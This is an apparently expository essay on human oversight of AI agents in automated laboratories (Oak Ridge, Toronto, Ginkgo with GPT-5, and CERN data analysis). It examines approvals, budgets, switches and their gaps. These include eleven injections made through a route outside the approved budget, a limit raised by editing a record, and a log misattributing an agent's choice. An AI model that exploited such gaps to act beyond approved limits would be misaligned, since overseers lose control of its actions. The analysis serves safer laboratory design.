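Both human reviews happened before the beam touched a film, when changing the plan would have wasted nothing. The agent pauses came too late for the spot just measured but in time for the next one, so the damage from the wrong sputtering time was limited to one spot per film. No human review before the start could have done this, because the necessary information did not exist yet.

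The reviewer had good but incomplete information. At 10:07, about an hour after the launch, the researcher told the agent to start checking cross-sections of each crater, and at 10:52 pointed out that the checks didn't cover how well the craters lined up. A person had approved the criteria that morning with both gaps in them, so it makes sense for a person to look closely at the first few measurements, while most of the sample is still untouched.

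The researcher had real power to refuse, because nothing could start without them and they could pause the run or overrule the agent at any time. The agent could also pause the instrument, but it could end the whole run only if the operator had given it that authority.

The reviews would have been difficult to bypass during the run, because human and agent commands went through the same file and the same safety limits, and were recorded in the same event log. According to the paper, the agent decided during planning to measure the films in reverse order in the second half, but the log lists this as a human instruction at 10:25, after the run had begun.

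The weak point may be the step from plan to program. In the main paper, the researcher inspects the finished program at the second review. But in the actual reviews, according to the supplement, the first confirmed that all the positions were unused and that no earlier results had leaked to the agent. The second covered the plan in words, and the agent wrote the program only after that approval. If nobody then read the program, a mistake in translating the plan could have reached the instrument, with only the interlocks and built-in command limits to stop it. VERID's operators avoided this by approving the exact script that would run, and a laboratory copying the Oak Ridge design could do the same.

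## One approval for a whole campaign

At Oak Ridge, the researcher approved a plan that specified how the agent should respond to most kinds of result. Liu and colleagues' University of Toronto agent has more freedom. A researcher approves limits once, and within them the agent chooses a measurement, interprets the result and chooses the next measurement until it has an answer or runs out of budget.

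The test campaign used the 28-well plate from the dye experiment. The plate held six oxidant systems, each at four loadings (amounts relative to the starting material), and four control wells. The agent had proposed this design, and chemists reviewed it and pipetted the plate by hand. The reactions ran for 16 hours, and the chemists stopped them before the campaign began. The agent had to choose which wells to inject into an instrument that separates a mixture and weighs its components.

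### What the researcher approves

The agent turns the researcher's request into a card with buttons to approve or deny it. Approval covers six things.

| Item | In this campaign |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find the oxidant and loading that make the most dye |
| Metric | Dye signal divided by that of a reference compound added to every well |
| Method | A fixed seven-minute separation |
| Injection volume | 0.2 microlitres |
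| Budget | 20 injections |
| Allowed wells | Only wells registered on the plate |

Before the card appears, software checks that the instrument can run the proposed method. If the researcher denies the request, it remains a draft and nothing reaches the instrument.

The agent has a switch, separate from the approval, that the researcher can turn off at any time. Turning it off takes effect before the agent's next action that would change anything. An emergency stop overrides both the approval and the switch.

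The switch also lets the agent submit single injections outside any campaign, which gives it a second route to the instrument. The eleven injections that ran before the approval used this route. They did not count towards the budget, so the agent made 31 injections on this plate, only 20 of them under the approved limits. A budget can limit the total only if it covers every route. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, works this way. Its services check the remaining budget before each call and afterwards deduct what the call used.

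### From request to injection

Each request from the agent must pass three sets of checks before it reaches the instrument. The laboratory server first checks the emergency stop, the switch, the approved limits and the method. A database service then confirms that the sample exists and belongs to a project the user may access. Finally, a service on the instrument's own computer reserves the instrument, checks the method against a second list, and confirms that the queue has room. If any check fails, the agent receives an error message with the reason and can try something else.

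When a measurement finishes, a small program called the watcher copies the file into the shared workspace and wakes the agent. The agent rereads the saved campaign record each time instead of relying on the earlier conversation, so a campaign can continue after a restart. But the record also contains the limits, so anyone who can edit it can change them.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing workflows with AI agents, instead requires a person's approval before every workflow submission, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Approval that frequent would be hard to sustain overnight for a plate of 28 wells.

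### Twelve refusals in 465 calls

The agent made 465 tool calls during the campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet switched the agent on | 1 |
| A campaign already existed for this experiment | 2 |
| Another session had reserved the instrument | 2 |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
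| The queue was full | 1 |

Only the first refusal concerned a person's permission. The agent had tried to inject a sample before the researcher turned on the switch, and it then posted the request in the shared workspace for her to review. Two more refusals blocked attempts to start a second campaign, which could have produced conflicting limits. The other nine were routine errors about queues and duplicates.

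No refusal involved a forbidden well, an unapproved method or an injection over budget. The agent apparently never tried any of these, which is a good sign, but it means the run did not test the checks that enforce the approval. The low refusal rate of 2.6% is also weak evidence about the checks, because many of the 465 calls only read files or analysed data. A laboratory could test the checks in an afternoon by requesting an unregistered well, the wrong method and one injection too many.

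All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes, when the researcher was also setting up the campaign. Later, she sent no messages for 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If every injection had needed her approval, none of the 13 wells would have run.

People can also spend a lot of time choosing experiments. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a catalyst campaign in which human reasoning took 34.7 hours across 160 experiments, or 13 minutes each. An AI agent needed about one hour in total. But the agent made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught, and the human team found a catalyst that was more active on average.

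The Toronto agent produced usable data for 26 of the 28 wells and flagged the other two as probable failed transfers. Potassium permanganate was clearly the best oxidant. Three others reached only 7% to 8% of its best signal and were too close to each other to rank reliably. Three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye, and a reference sample later confirmed it.

The limits left one result unexplained. At the four permanganate loadings, from lowest to highest, the dye signal was 30%, 78%, 27% and 100% of the maximum. The drop at the third loading could be real chemistry or a pipetting mistake. The agent could repeat an injection but not a reaction, and the plate had only one well for each condition.

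### The budget that changed after approval

The researcher asked for every well to be measured, which meant raising the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface could not amend approved limits, so the increase bypassed the approval step, and the checks enforced the new number from then on. Liu and colleagues write that the agent cannot change its own limits, but they do not say who edited the campaign record. If an agent's tools could write to that record, the limit would hold only as long as the agent chose to respect it.

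The extra ten injections turned out to be unnecessary. When the campaign began, 16 wells were still unmeasured, and the agent used exactly 20 injections, one for each of those wells and four for repeats. Only a later request to rerun the two failed wells would have exceeded the original budget. The instrument service refused the first rerun because somebody was operating the instrument directly, and there is no further injection of the second well in the log.

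More importantly, the agent's task changed. It was supposed to decide which wells were worth measuring, but now it had to measure them all and could choose only the order and the repeats. A form with a field for the purpose of the larger budget would have revealed this, and might also have shown that 20 injections were enough.

### What an amendment needs

Some changes need no amendment if the original approval allows for them. *EMA´s Questions and Answers relating to Flexibility in Manufacturing Conditions* explains that a drug manufacturer in Europe can work anywhere within an approved range without making a formal change, but must make one to go outside it. Similarly, a Toronto researcher could approve 20 injections plus a reserve of ten for failed wells.

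Animal research has rules for changes that go beyond the original approval. *Guidance on Significant Changes to Animal Activities* (2014), from the US National Institutes of Health, requires a new objective, a new species or a more painful procedure to go back to the review committee. Researchers can switch to a different anaesthetic under a policy the committee has already approved, once a vet confirms that the policy fits the case. They can increase the number of animals under such a policy without a vet's confirmation, and they need no approval to use fewer animals.

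*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents that spend money, is much stricter about increases. Raising any spending limit requires the owner's fingerprint or face scan, while extending an expiry date needs only an ordinary confirmation. The difference makes sense because the spending limit is the main protection against an agent that wastes or steals money. On the Toronto plate, ten more injections would have used two microlitres of existing samples and about two and a half hours of instrument time. A standing policy could allow that, but it should not allow ten more reactions with a scarce or toxic reagent.

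The change in task deserved more attention than the change in number. Under the NIH scheme, a new objective would get a full review even if the budget stayed the same.

The request should state exactly what would change. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that any expansion of an agent's permissions have a separate approval request that explains what the expansion would add and whether a less intrusive option exists. Before a change to a hazardous chemical process, the Washington Administrative Code's *Management of change* requires employers to consider the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, any new operating procedures, how long it will last, and who has to authorize it. A request for ten more injections might take three lines.

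Software also has to detect when something changes without a request. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined eight programs that connect AI agents to tools or scan those tools for risks. It found no sign that any of them asks for approval again when an approved tool starts accepting a wider range of inputs, though it could not settle two cases. The laboratory equivalent would be a method that the researcher approves by name and somebody later edits.

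One remedy is to compute a short code, or fingerprint, from the exact contents of the approved limits and refuse every request if the record no longer matches it. *AESP* uses digital signatures for a similar purpose, applying a change only if the human owner has signed it. Either method would have blocked the unapproved edit in Toronto and taken perhaps a minute of the researcher's time, since she was already there.

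The campaign could continue under the old limits while she decided whether to approve new ones. The Toronto agent still had 16 wells to measure and 20 injections available, so it would have had plenty of work.

### Keeping the results after a change

An amendment should also specify which earlier results still count. Möller and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the Toronto team, open a new campaign after the operator approves and transfer the valid results to it. The Toronto software rejects a second set of limits for the same experiment, so it would need a way to replace the first.

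They used this procedure twice with a robot that mixes ethanol, soap and water and measures the angle at which a droplet meets a surface. The target angle was 65°. The first campaign allowed up to 60% ethanol, although the robot could only reach about 50%. When the software proposed a mixture the robot couldn't make, the program recorded an angle of 180°, the worst possible result. The software's next eight proposals all stayed below 20% ethanol. The operator approved a new limit of 50%, and the agent transferred the 13 valid results to a second campaign.

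The second campaign kept the 180° rule. A lamp had shifted slightly, so the camera failed to measure two droplets, and the program recorded both as terrible results even though both mixtures were close to the best found so far. The agent recognised the mistake and proposed a third campaign that treated failed measurements as missing. The operator approved it, and 18 valid results carried over, so nobody had to repeat an experiment.

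The first amendment corrected the ethanol limit but left the faulty rule in place. A reviewer who had checked the transferred data and asked how the program recorded failures could have caught the rule then. The campaign ended at 67.8°, and the agent concluded that 65° probably couldn't be reached with those ingredients.

Sometimes the agent will ask for a larger budget, and its estimate of what it needs may be too low. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five AI models at each step of a task how much more budget they would need. On all four kinds of task, from puzzles to warehouse management, every model underestimated more often than it overestimated. On tasks they later failed, the models still predicted success in more than 70% of cases after using 60% of the budget. The models are older than the one in Toronto, and none of the tasks involved a laboratory. Still, a researcher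 who receives a request for ten more injections should probably check what the last ten achieved.

### How the budget changed the search

Because the physical campaign measured every well, it could not show whether the agent makes good choices when it has to leave some out. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran 23 simulated campaigns with the same agent and checks. A simulated instrument returned the stored file for each well the agent selected. The budgets ranged from 1 to 28 injections, with three campaigns for most budgets but only one each for 20 and 28.

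With one or two injections, the agent never found the best well. It succeeded in two of three campaigns with four injections and in all 14 campaigns with eight or more. Random choice would succeed in all 14 only about once in 6,500 attempts. The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

But random choice is a weak baseline, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a chemist picks one loading, measures all six oxidants at it, and then tries the best oxidant at the other three loadings. Permanganate is the best oxidant at every loading on this plate, so she would find the best well by the ninth injection at the latest. If she picked the loading and the order at random, she would reach it in 6.9 injections on average, not counting controls and retries. That is about as good as the agent, though the rule would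 work less well on a plate where no oxidant was so clearly the best.

The agent may also have preferred permanganate from the start because it is a familiar strong oxidant. Möller and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents chose experiments about equally well when researchers randomly shuffled the measured results. This suggests that those agents were relying on prior knowledge. Shuffling the stored files among the Toronto wells would test whether this agent learns from what it measures.

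*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) reports a fairer comparison on another task. An AI agent and a Bayesian optimization program each mixed coloured liquids to match three targets. The agent needed 52% fewer attempts than the program for the first target and 32% fewer for the second. It matched the third within 11 attempts, while the program had not succeeded after 48. The agent took 19 seconds per decision and the program took 16.

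The Toronto agent spent 10 to 24 minutes reasoning in campaigns with budgets of 8 to 24 injections, and each injection took 15 minutes in the simulation. The agent's reasoning took roughly a minute per injection, which lengthened the campaigns by less than a tenth. On the droplet robot, which takes about one measurement a minute, a minute of reasoning per measurement would halve the output.

With the largest budget, 28 injections, which was enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one at its 21st injection. That was about three and a half hours later than it typically took with a tight budget. A plain row-by-row order would have reached the same well at the 20th injection. This result comes from a single campaign, so it could be chance.

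The agent's approach was partly defensible, because the instructions asked for the best loading of every oxidant as well as a ranking, and the order does not affect the final answer if the agent measures every well. But the instructions also told it to use as few injections as possible, and the generous budget seems to have outweighed that. A researcher who wants the best condition quickly should say so, and should not assume a large budget is harmless just because the agent doesn't have to use it all.

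Experiments with web-search agents suggest that an agent has to see its budget for this effect to occur. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents limits of 30 or 100 searches without showing them how many remained. The agents made about 14 searches under either limit. Agents that could see the remaining budget searched broadly when it was large and narrowly when it was small. However, their instructions told them to do this, whereas the Toronto agent had no instructions about search strategy. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) describes a search method designed to explore less as its budget runs down.

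The software can therefore enforce a different number from the one the agent sees. A researcher could approve all 28 injections but release eight first, which was enough to find the best well in all three simulated campaigns with that budget. The software should then release the other 20 automatically and send her a report. If it waited for her approval instead, the delay would average 5.3 hours for someone who works eight hours a day, more than the 3.5 hours saved.

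### What the campaign did not test

Nobody pressed the emergency stop during the physical campaign. It is supposed to block new submissions and keep the watcher from waking the agent, but it lets an injection already under way finish. Liu and colleagues do not say what happens to runs already waiting in the queue, which holds up to 20. At 15 minutes each, a full queue could keep the instrument busy for five hours, so a test of the stop should start with one. They also did not test a campaign in which a preset condition stops the work and calls a person, as the ion-source fault did at Oak Ridge.

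The lack of a chemical hazard check mattered little because chemists had already reviewed and prepared the plate, but Liu and colleagues suggest adding El Agente Seguro, an AI agent for chemical safety, to assess the hazards before anyone approves the limits.

The agent also never chose a new reaction to run. Möller and colleagues tested the agent on RoboChem-Flex, a robot that runs reactions in a continuous flow of liquid. The operator supplied the available chemicals and the ranges, and the agent chose the conditions within them. Its best yield was 59% after 23 experiments. A campaign directed by people reached 71%, but needed 50 experiments and more than twice as much starting material.

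That campaign relied on people much more than a single approval would suggest. The operator sent 69 messages over five days. The robot was busy for only 34 of the 128 hours, mainly because it sat idle at night and during a 45-hour stop to prepare the hardware. A technician also had to confirm in person that each vial was in the right place before any chemistry could begin. The Toronto checks include no equivalent step, because a swapped vial there would only have spoiled a measurement. On RoboChem-Flex, a swapped vial could have put the wrong chemical into the reactor without failing any software check.

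## Review between rounds: GPT-5 and Ginkgo's cloud laboratory

In Toronto, changing the plan meant amending an approval that was already in force. Changes are easier when a campaign runs in large batches, because people can make them after the robots finish one batch and before the next is designed. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks worked this way when the language model GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots in Boston. Nobody had to approve each experiment, but people changed a great deal between rounds.

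Smith, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, wanted to lower the cost of making protein without living cells. Their method mixes DNA with lysate, the contents of burst *E. coli* cells, which still include the machinery for making protein. The mixture also needs salts, buffers, amino acids, an energy source and the building blocks of RNA. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield from the brightness.

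GPT-5's cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that Smith and colleagues calculate for the best earlier recipe. That recipe came from *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (Olsen, Copeland and colleagues, 2026).

### Six rounds in six months

GPT-5 designed whole 384-well plates, each with up to 78 recipes, four wells per recipe, plus standards and controls. Robots mixed the reactions and measured them after incubation, which alone usually took 20 hours. GPT-5 then took about an hour per cycle to analyse the results, write notebook entries and design more plates, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

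Smith and colleagues number their rounds from 0 to 5.

| Round | Plates | What people changed during or before it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | Stock solutions | First yields, with a lot of scatter early on |
| 1 | 32 | No major change reported | Cheaper reactions, similar yields |
| 2 | 64 | New reagents | Cheaper reactions, higher yields |
| 3 | 48 | DNA template, lysate, more reagents, software tools, internet access, Olsen and colleagues' recipe, more data | Large improvement in cost and yield |
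| 4 | 62 | No major change reported | Further improvement in both |
| 5 | 128 | A new way of scoring designs | Similar reaction costs, much higher yields |

The plates add up to 480. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 different recipes for them, but their figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives a total of 36,000 for all of the roughly 580 plates that the laboratory ran.

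The first three rounds took about four months and the last three took two, with almost the same number of plates in each half. The later rounds therefore averaged about 20 days each, and a full day of human review before each one would have added about 5% to its length.

### Controls that work without reading each plate

Every design first had to pass an automatic check in Pydantic, a software library that tests whether data follow a set of rules, called a schema. The schema specified the layout of the plate, the standards and controls, the number of repeats, the reagents in stock and the volumes that the robots could dispense. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed. It doesn't report the failure rate, so it is hard to tell how much difference the check made.

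Smith and colleagues describe the schema as a filter for scientific validity, but the rules they list are mostly about whether the robots can carry out the design. A mixture could satisfy all of them and still be unable to make protein.

Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols. GPT-5 could choose what went into a well, but not how the robots moved, which instruments they used or in what order. Its job was much narrower than that of VERID's agents, which wrote programs for the robot. Smith and colleagues chose this division so that the model would work on biology instead of debugging protocols. It also meant that people could review a protocol once and use it for hundreds of plates.

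The stock of reagents was a third control. GPT-5 proposed so many additions that the team asked it to rank them, then bought those that were commercially available, which ruled out most of the enzymes. Several of its suggestions, including cheaper building blocks for RNA, ended up in the best recipes.

A limit of this kind is hard to get around because a new chemical has to be physically added to the shelf, whereas somebody could change the approved number of injections in Toronto's campaign record by editing a file. Buying a chemical also takes time, which gives a person a chance to ask whether it is dangerous. A laboratory with more reactive chemicals would still need rules about combinations, like VERID's.

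GPT-5's ranked list also left out nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3 that is in all six of the best recipes.

### What changed before the largest gains

Some of the most useful human work was ordinary. GPT-5 reported in its early notebook entries that supposedly identical wells gave very different yields, with a standard deviation above 40% of the mean. Staff diluted some stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. The typical standard deviation fell to 17% of the mean.

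The uncertainty of an average is

uncertainty = scatter / √(number of repeats).

With four repeats per recipe, a scatter of 40% gives an uncertainty of 20%, and a scatter of 17% gives 8.5%. Reducing the uncertainty from 20% to 8.5% by repetition alone would take 22 wells per recipe, so a plate would fit only 14 recipes instead of 78. GPT-5 could detect the scatter in its data, but it could not test the stock solutions by hand to find the cause.

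The largest improvement came in round 3, after the team had changed nearly everything at once. Staff had switched to a different DNA template and improved the preparation of the lysate. They had also given GPT-5 a computer, data-analysis software, internet access and an early version of Olsen and colleagues' paper. The team also started sharing measurements it had previously withheld, such as dispensing errors and actual incubation times. The incubation times mattered because a busy laboratory sometimes left plates for 30 hours instead of 20, and without that information a model could attribute the extra protein to the recipe.

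Every plate in round 3 included these changes, so the study cannot show how much each one contributed. Even a rough comparison would have been useful. The team could have split the 48 plates into four groups of twelve, one for each combination of old or new materials with old or new tools and information. This would have slowed the search, since three-quarters of the plates would have lacked some improvement, and the team was trying to reduce costs rather than explain the reduction.

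Better experiments would not have settled the credit completely. Cost per gram is a ratio:

cost per gram = cost per litre / grams of protein per litre.

Suppose a litre of mixture costs $100 and makes one gram of product. Staff double the yield, which cuts the cost to $50 a gram. The model then halves the price of the mixture, which cuts the cost to $25 a gram. Staff appear to have saved $50 a gram and the model $25, but if the model had gone first, the credit would be reversed.

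The final result also reflects both GPT-5's recipes and the laboratory's protocol. At 3.04 grams per litre, the $422-per-gram recipe costs about $1,283 a litre, compared with $1,676 for the published one. About $329 of the $393 difference comes from using less lysate and DNA. The published recipe is 30% lysate, but Ginkgo's robots normally gave every reaction 25% lysate and a fixed, smaller dose of DNA. GPT-5's recipes had to work within those amounts, but the protocol produced that $329 saving.

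If the published recipe had kept its yield with the smaller amounts of lysate and DNA, it would have cost about $560 a gram, halfway between its original cost and $422. Nobody reports having tested this, and using less lysate may well produce less protein. Olsen and colleagues were also trying to reduce the cost of the other reagents, not of lysate and DNA, so total cost doesn't quite measure what they set out to improve. The yields also came from different laboratories.

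*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Michael Jewett, who led the earlier work, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own and said it was difficult to know how much his group's paper had helped. There is some evidence in the model's favour, because GPT-5 had suggested replacing the expensive building blocks of RNA with simpler, cheaper ones before it saw the paper. That change was central to Jewett's own savings.

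Smith and colleagues write that human intervention was largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials. That fairly describes what people did during a round, but it leaves out most of what they did between rounds. OpenAI acknowledges that improving the protocols required human oversight.

### Two bad plates in 480

Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in only two of the 480 plates. In the first, GPT-5 reduced the required 2 microlitres of base buffer to make room for other reagents, and the reactions exceeded the intended 20 microlitres. The schema evidently did not enforce that volume, and the team added a rule that did.

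Scientific American gives a slightly different account, probably of the same plate. Joy Jiao of OpenAI recalls that the model added so many new reagents that the amount of water became negative. Ginkgo's technicians noticed the problem and ran the experiment anyway, at a slightly larger volume. If this was the same plate, a person did review it and allowed it to run.

The second mistake was an arithmetic error in GPT-5's code, which converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. The resulting design added only glucose and ribose to the standard ingredients in each well. Without building blocks for RNA, the reactions made no protein. The design passed because the robots could dispense glucose and ribose.

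A rule could catch this mistake as well. It would need to accept any known source of each of the four standard building blocks and send unfamiliar substitutes to a person. A rule that required the four building blocks themselves would have rejected the $422 recipe, which replaces one of them with guanine, a simpler compound that the lysate can convert.

Two mistakes in 480 is a low rate, but it includes only the flaws people found. A plate that wastes half its wells on nearly identical recipes would look normal, so it would be harder to notice than a plate with no protein.

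Having a person read every plate would have saved at most two plates and taken 120 hours, assuming 15 minutes for each of the 480 plates. Even that pace allows less than 12 seconds for each of the 78 recipes on a plate. By comparison, Olsen and colleagues needed about 175 hours of laboratory work for their entire campaign.

Review saves money when

*q* × *s* × *L* > *c*,

where *q* is the share of plates with a serious flaw, *s* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* is the loss from running a flawed plate and *c* is the cost of reading one plate. Here *q* is 1 in 240. If the reviewer's time is worth $100 an hour and she never misses a flaw, review pays only if a bad plate costs more than $6,000. The ingredients for a whole plate cost about $13 at the published price. Plastic and robot time add to that, but Ginkgo's commercial service starts at $39 a run, so $6,000 is probably far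 more than the team lost on either plate.

The same calculation favours review when a plate is hard to replace. If each plate held patient samples worth $50,000, reviewing it would cost $25 and save about $208 on average. Some samples can't be replaced at any price, and 120 hours of review is a small precaution for those. Review also makes sense for dangerous plates, because one fire or toxic release could cost far more than reviewing every plate. *q* should then count only dangerous flaws. A laboratory that has seen none in 480 plates can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 0.6%, which may not be low enough.

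When plates are cheap and harmless, the reviewer's time is more useful between rounds. In this campaign, 120 hours spread over the five gaps would give her three working days in each. She could spend them looking into scattered measurements or choosing reagents, which affects every later plate.

### Scoring designs before the robots run them

The team also tried using AI to choose designs. In rounds 0 to 2, a second language model acted as a senior scientist, criticised each design and its justification, and gave it a score. In rounds 3 and 4, the team picked at random from the designs that passed the schema. In round 5, the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria that human experts had written to encourage thorough analysis and varied recipes.

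The scores from the simulated senior scientist had no clear link to the results. Some of the best recipes came from high-scoring designs and some from low-scoring ones, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring. This fits the rather weak record of experts and AI models at picking candidates from a list.

The comparison has serious limits, and Smith and colleagues do not treat it as conclusive. They stopped scoring in the same round that they changed the DNA, the lysate and the model's tools, so costs could have fallen even if random selection was worse. Round 5 is just as hard to interpret. Yields rose sharply with the new criteria, but that round also had twice as many plates as the one before and more past data to learn from.

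Choosing designs by score also makes it harder to tell whether the score predicts results, because the worst-scoring designs are less likely to run. Suppose the correlation between score and result is 0.5 across all designs. If the lab runs only the better-scoring half, the correlation among those would be about 0.33. A correlation of that size should still be detectable in the 242 plates of the first three rounds, but a weaker one could easily be missed. Each plate also gets one score for 78 recipes, so a plate with a mediocre score can contain the best recipe of the round.

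The team could have tested the score fairly in round 5 with almost no extra resources. It could have chosen 64 plates by score and 64 at random, and used the same materials and tools for both. Until somebody runs such a test, a laboratory has little reason to let a score like this replace a person's judgement, or to make the robots wait for the score.

### How people can steer a campaign

Kelsey Snapp and Keith Brown of Boston University make a more general case for human adjustment in *Driving school for self-driving labs*. They had recently finished a two-year campaign in which a robot tested the strength of 3D-printed structures in more than 25,000 experiments. They write that in most earlier campaigns, people did little after the start except restock materials. That is reasonable for a few days, but over months people will learn things they should act on.

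Snapp and Brown identify six settings that a person can adjust: the range of conditions, the measure of success, the statistical model, the rule for choosing the next experiment, how thoroughly the system searches for candidates, and which past results the model learns from. They recommend four kinds of plot for deciding when to adjust them. For instance, if the best results lie at the edge of the permitted range, the range is probably too narrow. If predictions and measurements barely agree, the system should explore more widely before it concentrates on the candidates that seem best.

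In their own campaign, a model trained on 13,250 results underestimated the best structures because it smoothed out the narrow peak where they lay. Training it on only the 4,060 results nearest the peak worked better, but 410 results were too few. Automatic rules for discarding odd results are risky in such a search, because the best structure will probably look odd too.

A person can make these adjustments while the robots keep running experiments, and the new setting applies from the next choice onward. Ginkgo's changes to the DNA and lysate were larger and fitted more naturally between rounds, because a change halfway through a batch would have made its plates hard to compare.

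The advice about ranges applies to the GPT-5 campaign. Lysate and DNA make up about 94% of the cost of the $422 recipe, but the standard protocol fixed the amounts of both. GPT-5 could affect that part of the cost only by getting more protein out of the same amounts. An operator who looked at the costs between rounds might have let the model vary the lysate and DNA too. There may have been good practical reasons not to, since one machine dispensed the same volume of lysate into every well.

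The measure of success deserves the same attention. The campaign scored recipes on only one glowing protein. When the team tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, only six reached yields high enough to see in a standard laboratory test. A laboratory that wants a general-purpose recipe should include some other proteins in the later rounds.

A team could ask GPT-5 to predict the yield of each recipe before the robots run it, since it has no statistical model that people could inspect in the way Snapp and Brown suggest. Comparing the predictions with the results would show whether its explanations were any good. In round 5, for example, reactions with the cheap ingredient spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. But GPT-5 chose which recipes contained spermidine, so those recipes may have been better in other ways. To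 check this, a person could ask for 39 pairs of recipes that differ only in spermidine, which would fit on one plate.

Christoph Scheurer and Karsten Reuter of the Fritz Haber Institute also want people to keep a controlling role inside the loop, though for a different reason. According to the institute, they argued in January 2025 that current AI can find the best experiments within a given framework but cannot question the framework or redefine the scientific problem. GPT-5 has since done a little of what they thought AI could not. It flagged the scatter in its data as a problem and requested reagents that people had not offered. But it could not act on either problem itself, and people had chosen the research problem. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz that humans are still good at picking the scientific questions.

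Scientists can also adjust what a model has learned. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a search for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into useful chemicals, using equipment that tested 30 catalysts in two hours. The team's model was made of separate curves, each showing how one property affected the prediction, and chemists could redraw a curve that contradicted what they knew about the reaction. The search took five weeks, against an estimated 60 for conventional work. The team did not compare it with a search in the same laboratory without the chemists' edits, so the faster equipment could account for most of the difference.

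Scheurer and Reuter add that people should be able to assess how an AI system responds to human changes. Ginkgo's campaign fell short of this in round 3, when so much changed at once. One improvement would be to include a reference plate with the same 78 recipes in every round, which would have taken up only one of the 48 plates in round 3. If the reference plate's yields rose, the cause would have to be the materials or the handling, because the recipes had not changed.

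## Approval before sealed data are opened: an example from particle physics

Between rounds, the Ginkgo team and GPT-5 could look at every result so far. This helps a search, but a result used to choose a recipe is weak evidence that the recipe is good, because a lucky measurement would have led to the same choice. Particle physicists address this problem with blinding, which means fixing the method of analysis before anyone looks at the data that will decide the question.

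*Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* cites Dunnington's measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio as an early example of blind analysis. The answer depended on an angle that he did not measure accurately until he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) traces the practice in particle physics to Luis Alvarez. He noticed that a group claiming to have found free quarks had corrected its raw data in several ways and decided which runs to keep. He suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks.

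A result can become biased towards the expected answer without anyone cheating. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes a physicist who compares her result with accepted theory and looks for a bug if they disagree. She will probably find one, and she keeps fixing bugs until the agreement is acceptable. Any bugs that pushed the result towards the expected answer remain. Opening the data is irreversible, even though it uses nothing up, because she can't then choose a method as if she had never seen the answer.

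In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) put their only human checkpoint at this step. Their agents run on Anthropic's Claude and analyse archived collisions from CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. A person prompts them, for example, to measure how often Higgs bosons decay into pairs of tau particles, heavy relatives of the electron. The agents choose the method, write the code and draft the report.

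### Seven phases and one human decision

| Phase | What the agents do | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Read published analyses, propose a method, define which data to seal | Four AI reviewers |
| Exploration | Check the data and simulations | The agents' own |
| Selection | Choose which collisions to keep, estimate the background | One AI reviewer per channel |
| Expected results | Run the statistics on artificial data | Four AI reviewers |
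| Partial opening | Repeat on a random 10% of the sealed data, draft the report | Four AI reviewers, then a person |
| Full opening | Analyse all the data, compare with the earlier steps | One AI reviewer |
| Documentation | Write the final report | Five AI reviewers |

The sealed data are the collisions in which the decay of interest would show up. Before the partial opening, the agents work with simulations and unsealed collisions. They also add a fake signal to artificial data and check that the analysis finds it.

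One of the AI reviewers never sees the system's rulebook, so it has to judge the physics as an outside referee would. Another checks the work against the rules line by line. A separate validator looks for impossible values, such as a negative number of events, and the agent that combines the reviews is not allowed to downgrade the validator's findings. A serious finding sends the phase back for correction.

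After the partial opening, the pipeline halts. The person receives a summary of the draft report, the AI reviewers' verdict, the results from the 10% sample and a seven-item checklist that includes whether the analysis recovered the fake signals. She can approve, request changes or stop the work. If she requests changes, the agents revise the analysis and the four reviewers read it again before it returns to her. Agents write the summary and the checklist, so she has to open the underlying files to see more than their account.

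In the rarest data, the 10% sample can reveal a crash or a gross mismatch, but not much else. The Higgs analysis kept 27,240 collisions, and only 71 fell into the category with the clearest signal, so a 10% sample would include about seven of those.

### Where the hours went

Eight analyses took about 5.5 hours on average to get from the prompt to the human decision, with a range of 3 hours 19 minutes to 7 hours 14 minutes. The agents were idle for some of that time while they waited for the limits on their AI subscription to reset. In a measurement of the Z boson, one such wait took up 88 of the 298 minutes. Another analysis spent about 170 of its 434 minutes processing collisions on a single processor core. These times exclude the person's review. In a September conference talk, *From Prompts to Publications*, Moreno (2026) put a whole analysis at roughly ten hours.

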